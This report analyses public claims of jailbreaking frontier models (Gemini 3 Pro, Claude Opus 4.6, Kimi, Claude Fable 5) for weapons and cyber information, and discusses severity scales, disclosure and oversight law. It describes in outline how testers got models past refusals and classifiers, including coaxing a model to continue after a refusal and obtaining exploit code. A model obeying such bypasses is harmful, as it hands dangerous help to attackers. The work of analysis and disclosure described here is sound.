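The rest of the claim is much harder to check. AIM Intelligence called the smallpox instructions "viable", but the article names no virologist who agreed. Gizbot, a technology news site, noted that the team had published neither its prompts nor its full results, so the details could not be fully verified. Withholding the prompts was responsible, but AIM Intelligence could have said, without helping an attacker much, how many requests it tried, how many succeeded, which version of the product it used and who judged the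 answers. Android Authority said it would update the article if Google replied to its request for comment, but the article contains no response.

Google had already tested what experts could get out of the model and reported the results in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published the month before. The model's answers to open-ended questions were generally accurate, but they consistently lacked the detail that an attacker with few or moderate resources would need, and they added little to what was already on the web. Experts who sought help with each stage of an attack found that, compared with using the internet alone, the model mainly saved them time in biology and chemistry.

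Outside testers similarly concluded that the model might save time for people with technical training but would be of minimal and sometimes negative use to people with less. An answer has negative use if it leads the reader away from something better, and an untrained person is unlikely to notice when this happens.

Google and AIM Intelligence therefore agree that the model can give accurate information, and disagree mainly about whether its answers are detailed enough to act on. Google's account is better supported because Google described its methods, used a web baseline and had outside testers. But Google also had a product to launch, did not name the testers who assessed chemistry and biology, and ran its full set of tests on a slightly earlier version of the model. Google also published no examples of the answers, so outsiders cannot compare the two sides' evidence. If Google is right,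 AIM Intelligence found a real failure of the safeguards, but the model could give an attacker little extra help.

### AIM Intelligence and Claude Opus 4.6

Two months later the company made a similar claim about Claude Opus 4.6. CIO Influence's *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* is essentially AIM Intelligence's own announcement. It quotes only the company's chief technology officer and includes no reply from Anthropic.

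Even the time in the headline is ambiguous. AIM Intelligence said it had bypassed the safeguards "in just 30 minutes following its release on February 6". This could mean either that the team worked for 30 minutes or that it succeeded within 30 minutes of the model's release.

The announcement is also inconsistent about what the model produced. Its opening paragraph names sarin and smallpox, but a later passage names anthrax and smallpox. The team may have obtained material on all three, and an editor or translator may have shortened the list differently each time. The difference matters because Anthropic's February risk report ranks biological threats with pandemic potential first. Smallpox belongs in that group, but sarin is a chemical and anthrax rarely spreads between people. To judge how serious the failure was, a reader would need to know how much of the material was about smallpox,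 and the announcement gives no breakdown.

The claim also gives no success rate and leaves out whether the team used the ordinary public product with its classifiers on. It calls the weakness "near-universal", but the range of subjects the team tried is unclear. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and a short session on release day can't show that a method would keep working that long. But Anthropic isn't certain that this matters, because it admits that an attacker might get a detailed plan in one sitting and then carry it out without further help.

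In a risk report from the same month, Anthropic wrote that it had not become aware of any publicly known universal jailbreaks since May 2025. It was not replying to AIM Intelligence, and both statements could be true, because Anthropic counted a jailbreak as publicly known only if people could readily find it with an internet search, and AIM Intelligence had announced a result without publishing the method. Anthropic also wrote that it had learned of other jailbreaks privately, and that fixing them had taken longer than it had hoped.

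AIM Intelligence sells security testing, so it profits when companies worry that the built-in safeguards of AI models are weak. Its two announcements are good advertising because they involve famous models, well-known agents and round numbers of minutes. The claims could still be true, and a company that sells such tests is likely to be good at them, but its commercial interest is a reason to want evidence from someone else. In both cases, the public has only the company's word that the answers were accurate. An outsider can reasonably conclude only that AIM Intelligence probably got both models to discuss things they should have refused.

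### Kimi, and the absence of VX

A more recent claim shows how much a developer's response can help. *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026), a BBC article, reported that Mindgard, another company that tests AI security, had jailbroken two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot in July. Mindgard said the models, Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3 Swarm, had explained how to make biological weapons. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, said that once the jailbreak worked, the model would talk about any topic.

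Moonshot told the BBC that it was discussing the findings with Mindgard, and it began an internal review. A developer is unlikely to do this if it thinks a claim is invented, so the bypass is more credible than it would be on Mindgard's word alone. Mindgard also named the exact models and waited about two months before the story appeared. But even if the bypass worked, much of what the models wrote may be wrong. Moonshot's review could establish what they wrote, while biology specialists would need to assess whether the instructions would work.

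No tester names VX in these claims. Those who name an agent mostly choose sarin or smallpox, while others refer only to chemical or biological weapons. A less prominent claim about VX may exist, and the lack of a well-known one is not evidence that models are less likely to reveal information about VX than about other agents.

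## The Claude Fable 5 dispute and attempts to rate jailbreak severity

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government forced it offline because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic and the government disagreed mainly about the jailbreak's severity, which the industry had no agreed way to measure. The government's order was based on a cybersecurity finding, which is easy to confuse with a separate public claim from the same week that included chemistry.

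### The launch and the public claim

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems. Because Fable 5 was intended for the general public, Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that passed flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to block almost all biology queries at first because building a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

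Soon after the launch, a pseudonymous jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots and claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a long-known weakness of nearly all language models, but that the separate classifiers were still working. It also said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the others contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce dangerous content.

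The claim that outputs came from another model is plausible. When a chemistry question triggers a classifier, Opus 4.8 answers it, and a screenshot of that answer could easily be mistaken for one from Fable 5. But if any of the chemistry answers came from Fable 5, the classifier did not block them, either because they were harmless or because it wrongly failed to flag them. Anthropic, which alone has the logs, says they were harmless.

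Anthropic also defined "jailbreak" narrowly, counting only methods that get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Under the broader definition, getting past the model's refusals is enough, because refusal training is also a safeguard. Pliny may well have defeated that one safeguard without obtaining anything dangerous.

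### The order of 12 June

The government acted on a different finding. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding on 11 June. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

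A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The formal order came at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

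The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. The government had not published the letter or its legal basis, which Just Security thought was probably a 2018 law that lets the department require licences for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The public evidence for the order is all about hacking, not chemical or biological weapons.

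The public claim may still have played some part. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* says a second researcher's jailbreak claim had reportedly also alarmed the administration. The article doesn't name the researcher, who could have been Pliny. No official appears to have publicly cited the chemistry content.

### What the two sides said about the bypass

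Officials told Fortune (2026) that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the bypass gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. An official told Axios that the administration didn't see other companies' models as national security threats because they fell short of Mythos.

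Many of the officials' complaints were about Anthropic's behaviour. One said the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Another, quoted by IAPP from Politico, called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." People close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything, and the company said the government had explicitly approved the release.

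Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do the same thing. On 12 June it described the finding as a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also discover. Its fuller account on 30 June also mentioned the exploit code, which the first statement had left out. By then, Anthropic had given the same exploit task to eight other models, and all of them could do it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

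Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, appears to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report and commented publicly. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she called the behaviour ordinary defensive work and the order misguided. Her view calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, though she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the order, but it is weaker evidence about the bypass because Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the report. Senator Mark Warner accepted that export restrictions on frontier models might sometimes be justified, but said they needed a transparent process with clear rules.

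The critics have the better public evidence, since Anthropic named the models that matched Fable 5's results. But a US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests. It has not published the results, and it may have found more than Amazon did. Officials may also have worried less about the flaws in Amazon's report than about what else the same method could expose. Weaker models matched the results on easy flaws, but that doesn't rule out the method exposing harder ones. Anthropic says the method revealed no abilities unique to Mythos, but outsiders can't check this without the report.

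### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had solved the problem. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official as saying that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency found the first changes inadequate and prompted further fixes. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

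Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been wrong that it can't be fixed, at least for this technique, but right that a fix would have a drawback, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic also says CAISI considers both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards can still have a gap worth closing, so this is compatible with the official's account, but it makes a complete shutdown harder to justify.

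On 7 August, Anthropic relaxed its biology safeguards by narrowing the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests going to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 now handles most everyday health questions, while dual-use requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design go to Claude Opus 5.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Anthropic concluded that the industry needed a shared way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and in early July it published an early version called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

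| Axis | What reviewers judge | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | Public tools or other models can do the same |
| **Breadth** | How many different targets or tasks it works on | Many kinds of attack | A single vulnerability |
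| **Ease of weaponization** | How much effort and prompting skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | The model does most of the work | Skilled prompting and many retries |
| **Discoverability** | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | Already public | Months of specialist work, or known only to a trusted reporter |

Reviewers add up the scores and convert the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, reviewers stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise, they may raise the calculated level, for instance if a single output is dangerous enough by itself or no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it.

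Adding the scores is reasonable if each point represents multiplying the danger by a roughly constant factor, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying numbers. But a sum can't represent a factor of zero, so without the rule that stops the scoring, a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new would still get points for being easy and public.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes some of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack would get CJS-4, while a jailbreak that yields a textbook database attack would get CJS-0. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, before it became public in December 2021 would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now score zero because the baseline has moved and every scanner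 detects the flaw.

The scale would probably not have settled the June dispute, because the two sides disagreed about the capability gain. If Anthropic's account of Amazon's finding is right, the gain was zero and the rating is CJS-0, but the rating would be much higher if the bypass gave access to Mythos's full abilities.

It therefore matters a great deal who does the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the draft but object that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models and have an incentive to understate the severity. (Gleave's own organisation, FAR.AI, reports jailbreaks to developers.)

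Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises the same concern and adds a lesson from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the 0-to-10 scale for software flaws on which Anthropic modelled its draft. CVSS scores leave out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what the affected system does, and the US government has stopped basing its repair deadlines on them. The system's role matters for jailbreaks too, since a jailbroken customer-service bot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken model that controls important infrastructure. The newsletter's author would like OWASP, a software security nonprofit, to take over the work, and is a founding member of its scoring project.

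### How the axes would carry over to chemistry and biology

Anthropic's draft covers only cybersecurity, so this comparison is analysis, not something the company or its partners have proposed.

Capability gain would be the hardest axis to score. A tester can quickly find out whether an exploit works by running it on an isolated computer, but nobody can safely or, in most cases, legally test instructions for VX or smallpox. The score would therefore depend on expert opinion, which can vary widely.

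This makes the stop at zero risky. Suppose each level is five times as serious as the one below, and experts see a 90% chance that an answer adds nothing and a 10% chance that it should be rated CJS-4. Their best guess is zero, so the scoring would stop. But because CJS-4 is 625 times as serious as CJS-0, the answer's average severity is about 63 times that of CJS-0, between CJS-2 (25 times) and CJS-3 (125 times). Scoring on a chemical or biological scale should stop at zero only when reviewers have positive evidence that the answer adds nothing, for instance that the same complete answer is already easy to find.

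The capability axis would also undervalue help for beginners, because its highest score is for expert-level output or help that speeds up experts. Developers' lower danger thresholds for chemistry and biology concern help for people with only basic training. A jailbreak that raised thousands of these people to the level of a competent graduate could be very dangerous, even if an expert learned nothing from it.

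The breadth axis is based on the assumption that a technique does more damage if it works on many targets. This is usually true of hacking, and partly true of chemical attacks, whose effects stay local. But someone who releases a contagious virus may need to succeed only once. In Anthropic's draft, a technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero for breadth, and the biological equivalent might be a jailbreak that works for a single pathogen. Reviewers could raise the final level, but the most important cases would then depend on their discretion.

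For biology, a better measure of a jailbreak's breadth would be how many steps of one weapons project it covers, rather than how many pathogens. Even this measure would not account for a skilled team that lacks only one step, because a very narrow jailbreak could be enough for that team.

Ease of weaponization would need to be split into two scores, one for the effort of getting answers from the model and one for the effort of using them. In hacking, the model's output can itself be the weapon, but in chemistry and biology someone still has to do the physical work. Most novices in the Active Site trial failed at that work, even with no safety classifiers in place. If a single score covered only getting the answers, a jailbreak that worked on the first try would rate high for ease, although the attack itself would still be hard. If the score also covered the laboratory work, nearly every jailbreak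 would rate low and the score would no longer distinguish between them.

A different problem with discoverability is that it concerns the technique, not the answers people have already obtained with it. When a jailbreak exposes a software flaw, the software's owner can often patch it, which makes the saved exploit much less useful, but no patch can recall instructions for making a nerve agent. A chemical or biological scale should therefore also consider how long a jailbreak was open, how many people used it and what they received. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, so it could estimate these for a recent jailbreak but perhaps not for one used quietly for months.

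The rule against lowering a severity level would carry over to biology fairly well, because it limits a developer's ability to play down an embarrassing result. But first scores in biology would often be guesses, so reviewers should be able to correct a score if specialists later find that the instructions could not work.

### Whether a wider standard has appeared

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have published a chemical or biological version of the scale. On 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for work on other catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's biology update four days later contained no severity ratings. The cybersecurity version still seems to be a draft, and the industry has not visibly agreed on any standard for severity.

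Other groups have published related standards. Resilient Cyber reports that OWASP's scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general has reached version 0.8. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces a benchmark, also unfinished at version 0.5, for how well models resist jailbreaks. FAR.AI launched a minimum standard for safeguards together with its AI Security Leaderboard. The MLCommons and FAR.AI standards measure how hard a model is to jailbreak, whereas a severity scale measures how much harm a particular jailbreak could do.

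BioTIER may be the most useful starting point for biology, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers draw on it when they write their grading rules. A reviewer could try a new jailbreak on the questions that SecureBio thinks models should refuse for everyone, then count the topics on which the model answers. This would give a repeatable score for breadth, but experts would still need to judge capability gain.

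## What developers and testers publish and what they withhold

Almost nobody outside Anthropic, Amazon and the US government had read the evidence in the Fable 5 dispute, so a severity scale alone would not have ended it. Outsiders also can't see all the evidence behind claims about chemical and biological jailbreaks, because testers and developers withhold part of what they find, often for good reasons. Readers have to decide how far to trust what is published.

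### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Developers and testers have three main reasons to withhold a jailbreak. Other people could copy the method. The developer may need time to fix the fault, and Anthropic has admitted that some fixes took longer than it had hoped. And if the model's answer was correct, nobody can take it back once people have saved it.

How strong these reasons are depends on what the tester would be publishing:

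| What a tester could publish | Danger | How long the danger lasts | What readers could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The jailbreak method** | Other people use it | Until every affected developer has fixed it | Whether the result can be repeated |
| **The model's answer** | Someone follows it | Indefinitely | Whether the answer is right |
| **The test record** (model version, settings, attempts, success rate, who judged the answers) | Very little | – | How much weight the claim deserves |

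Many public claims leave out most of the test record too, as AIM Intelligence's did, although the arguments for secrecy barely apply to it.

Keeping a method secret also protects less when many people are looking for it. Suppose ten groups each have a 10% chance per month of independently finding the same jailbreak. There is a 65% chance that at least one of them finds it within a month, and a 96% chance within three months. Publishing the jailbreak would still be worse, because it would give the method to everyone, but a developer that takes three months to fix it can't assume that nobody else has found it.

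When developers keep their tests secret, nobody else can check their claims, and they are left to grade themselves. McCaslin and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions data, and Merck, which for years obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx. Those companies deceived people on purpose. There is no evidence that an AI developer has done the same with its chemical or biological misuse tests, but outsiders would have trouble telling if one did.

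Customers, such as a university that wants a model for its biology students, also can't compare products if each developer describes its own jailbreaks in its own terms. Asking the models a few dangerous questions won't help much, since the four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard looked almost equally safe until the testers used jailbreaks.

### The H5N1 precedent

Biologists had a similar argument in 2011 and 2012. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use in place of people in flu research. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. Supporters of publication said the results would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature, while opponents feared that someone would use the papers to create such a strain.

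In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The journals wanted the government to find a way to pass those details to scientists and health officials who needed them. Nobody set up such a system in time. It required deciding who qualified across many countries, and export and freedom-of-information laws made the task harder.

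A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the advisory board considered revised versions and changed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government still made Fouchier obtain an export licence. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

The compromise failed largely because there was no trusted channel for sharing the sensitive details when people needed one. AI testers are better placed because the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, already handle confidential material from developers.

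A bigger difference is that editors and peer reviewers had read the H5N1 flu papers in full, so the argument was about whether to publish the results, not whether the teams had obtained them. Often no independent expert has read the answer behind a jailbreak claim, so withholding it leaves open whether the claim is true. The case for showing the answer to an expert in confidence therefore seems stronger than it was for the flu papers. The case for keeping it from the public also seems stronger, because a jailbroken answer has much less scientific value than those papers had.

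### Private reports and bounties

In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw often tells the maker privately and sets a date for publishing it. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days. The deadline gives the maker time to fix the flaw and a reason to hurry, and the maker can't block publication.

Bounties for biological jailbreaks usually give the developer much more control. Participants in Anthropic's programme sign a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI required one for its 2025 biology bounty. The developer sees the method and the answers, judges how serious they are and decides what to make public. This is a sensible way to handle dangerous text, and it gets flaws fixed, but a participant who thinks the developer has underrated a flaw or left it unfixed may be unable to say so publicly. With very little loss of safety, an agreement could keep the answers secret permanently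 but let participants publish the test record after a fixed period.

Mindgard's work on Moonshot's Kimi models was closer to the software convention. Mindgard found the jailbreak about two months before the BBC reported it in September 2026, and Moonshot evidently did not stop Mindgard from naming the models in that report. Fox News' *Moonshot AI probes Kimi model after bioweapon instruction findings* also reports Moonshot's internal investigation, but outsiders won't learn from it whether the biological instructions were right unless Moonshot publishes the result or lets someone else review it.

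Waiting for a fix before publishing achieves less when anyone can download the model, as with the Kimi K2 models Moonshot has released. A tester can still justify withholding the method, but has no obvious date for releasing it.

At FAR.AI, Timm and colleagues published their scores and some abridged transcripts, and sent the full transcripts privately to the affected developers. FAR.AI published the ranking itself, so developers could not withhold poor scores. The developers can check whether FAR.AI's grader judged the answers fairly, and one with a poor score has good reason to object to mistakes that count against it. However, a developer has no reason to point out successes that the grader missed, which was the more common error. Sending the same transcripts to a government institute would let someone without a stake in the scores check the grading on the public's behalf.

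### What developers cut from their own reports

Anthropic explains its redactions in the introduction to its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6. The report covers harm that the model might cause through its own actions, not chemical or biological misuse. Anthropic removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it.

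Anthropic's technical staff, including its internal Stress-Testing Team, could read the unredacted text, and the company promised to show it to some outside reviewers. It asks all the reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. This is a useful check because a reviewer can object if the company uses safety as an excuse to hide something embarrassing, though Anthropic decides what to redact.

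The two reasons for redaction also require different judges. A weapons expert can say whether a passage would help an attacker. Judging commercial sensitivity means weighing the company's interest against the public's, which the company is badly placed to do impartially. If Anthropic labelled each redaction with its reason, readers could at least see how much of the missing text concerned weapons.

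A later report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research shows how a public version can mislead without stating anything false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. It also thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

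A company could describe a model as "below the threshold" for biological risk whether the model was nowhere near it or the company's experts had argued about it for weeks. Anthropic told readers that the decision for Claude Mythos 5 was much less clear than for earlier models. Redaction can easily remove this kind of detail.

### GAO's anonymous results

GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), a report on planning conventional attacks with chatbots, names the four products but gives their results under the letters A to D. GAO chose the four most used chatbots and randomly assigned each a letter and a scenario involving either explosives or the power grid.

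Every chatbot refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point, before GAO got past its safeguards with common techniques. GAO asked experts which parts of the plans its staff could safely check. This is a good model for chemistry and biology, where staff could safely check much less.

All four chatbots failed by helping to plan an attack, so the anonymity hides only which product helped with which plan. Publishing that information would not have allowed a fair ranking, because GAO gave each chatbot only one of the two scenarios, and it might have helped an attacker choose a product for a particular plan. Anonymity would be much harder to defend in a test that some products passed, because customers could not tell which ones were safe.

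GAO also interviewed officials from the four companies and printed their comments in appendices, along with its own evaluation of them. The companies could object publicly but had no veto. GAO sent the report first to Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested it. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) dates the report to 16 October and its public release to 18 November. A month's delay is short for government, but several of the developers had released new models by then.

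### Evaluators inside the companies

In a newer arrangement, outsiders see far more than the public does and publish their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's reasons for not publishing everything itself were much the same as those it had given for its redactions. It also listed conditions for a good evaluator, including expertise and holding no shares in the company.

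METR's six-member team works in Anthropic's offices with Anthropic's equipment. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

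Both arrangements give evaluators more freedom than they used to have. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The four developers in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* received private reports and approved which non-public information METR could use in the public one.

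| Evaluator | Access | What the company can do to a report |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at OpenAI, June 2026** | Particular models and documents | Review and approve it before publication |
| **METR at four developers, early 2026** | Internal models and non-public information | Decide which non-public information appears |
| **METR at Anthropic, from October 2026** | Similar to an employee's | Require narrow redactions, but not veto it |
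| **Four assessors at OpenAI, from November 2026** | Within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

A developer's right to approve a report does not always change much. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, one of its authors, listed what METR had redacted and said none of it affected the conclusions or the tone. But the power to block reports can distort what the public sees even if a company rarely uses it. Suppose evaluators find serious problems in four of ten models. If the developers block three of those four reports, the public sees seven reports, one of which describes a serious problem, so the rate appears to be 14% instead of 40%. If the evaluators may at least say that a report or passage is missing, readers know the 14% is unreliable.

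METR has this right at Anthropic and has already needed it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that they have to trust its judgement on the central points.

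METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before the programme began that METR could not do the job. Some of METR's staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thought METR had too few people and would probably have to decline the work by the standards of accountancy. METR's November reports suggest that it is willing to contradict Anthropic in public, which answers part of the criticism. But Gyges also pointed out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority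 at any time. A bank has no such power over the supervisors who work inside it, to whom Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators.

These programmes have so far done little for chemistry and biology. METR's November reports are about AI research, and none of OpenAI's four assessors specialises in biological weapons. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. SecureBio has the expertise and is one of Anthropic's evaluators, but Anthropic gives all of them except METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

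SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra exposed a lapse in refusals that OpenAI's customers could not have seen. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had listed protection against blind spots as one purpose of outside assessment, and SecureBio's finding seems a good example. With access like METR's, an evaluator like SecureBio could also read the conversations behind a disputed jailbreak.

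### What the law requires

Developers chose all of these arrangements and could end them. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, makes a similar point about the five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, where the company acted voluntarily and without legal guardrails. Laws in three US states and the European Union do require some disclosure:

| Law | When it applies | Main duties |
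|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| **Illinois's SB 315** | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar to California's, plus an annual independent audit |
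| **EU AI Act and its code of practice** | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Give regulators a safety framework and a report on each model, and report serious incidents |

If a security company announced that it had obtained nerve agent instructions from a well-known chatbot, and the developer replied that they were harmless, California's law would probably not require the developer to report anything. A critical safety incident generally involves death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, so a jailbreak that has hurt nobody doesn't count. Reports of incidents that do count are exempt from the state's public records law.

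Other parts of SB 53 are more useful here. The law forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The developer might be breaking the law if it knew the instructions were dangerous and said otherwise, and an employee who reported this to the attorney general could be legally protected. Developers may redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore recover the redacted text and might expose a lie, but only after someone had grounds to suspect one.

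New York's law is largely modelled on California's. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that the law covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, but that would not help with the disputed claim if the jailbreak isn't an incident.

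Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor could check how a developer handled the jailbreak reports it received and whether it fixed the faults as it had promised in its own rules. That would improve on self-grading. But an annual audit comes too late for most disputes, and an auditor who works as an accountant does can confirm that a company followed its procedure without determining whether a chemical recipe works.

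The European rules come closest to letting outsiders check a developer's claims. Companies that sign the code of practice promise to give suitable outside evaluators access to their models and not to retaliate against those who test and publish in good faith. They normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding, unless publication would materially increase the risk. That exception would rightly cover the text of a model's answer about weapons, but it should not cover the number of attempts or the model version. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta has refused, but the AI Act still binds it.

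The Act also lets the European Commission's AI Office demand documents and test a model, alone or with independent experts. The office could therefore obtain the developer's records, ask the security company for its transcript and have chemists read the answer. It doesn't appear to have done this publicly in any jailbreak dispute, and confidentiality rules would keep most of the evidence from the public.

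None of the four laws requires anyone to carry out such a check or announce the result. A government institute could already do so if the tester and the developer both agreed, much as McCaslin and colleagues recommend for sensitive details of capability tests. For AIM Intelligence's claims, the institute could have stated whether the public product's filters were on, how many attempts succeeded and whether a specialist found the answers complete, without publishing any of the answers.
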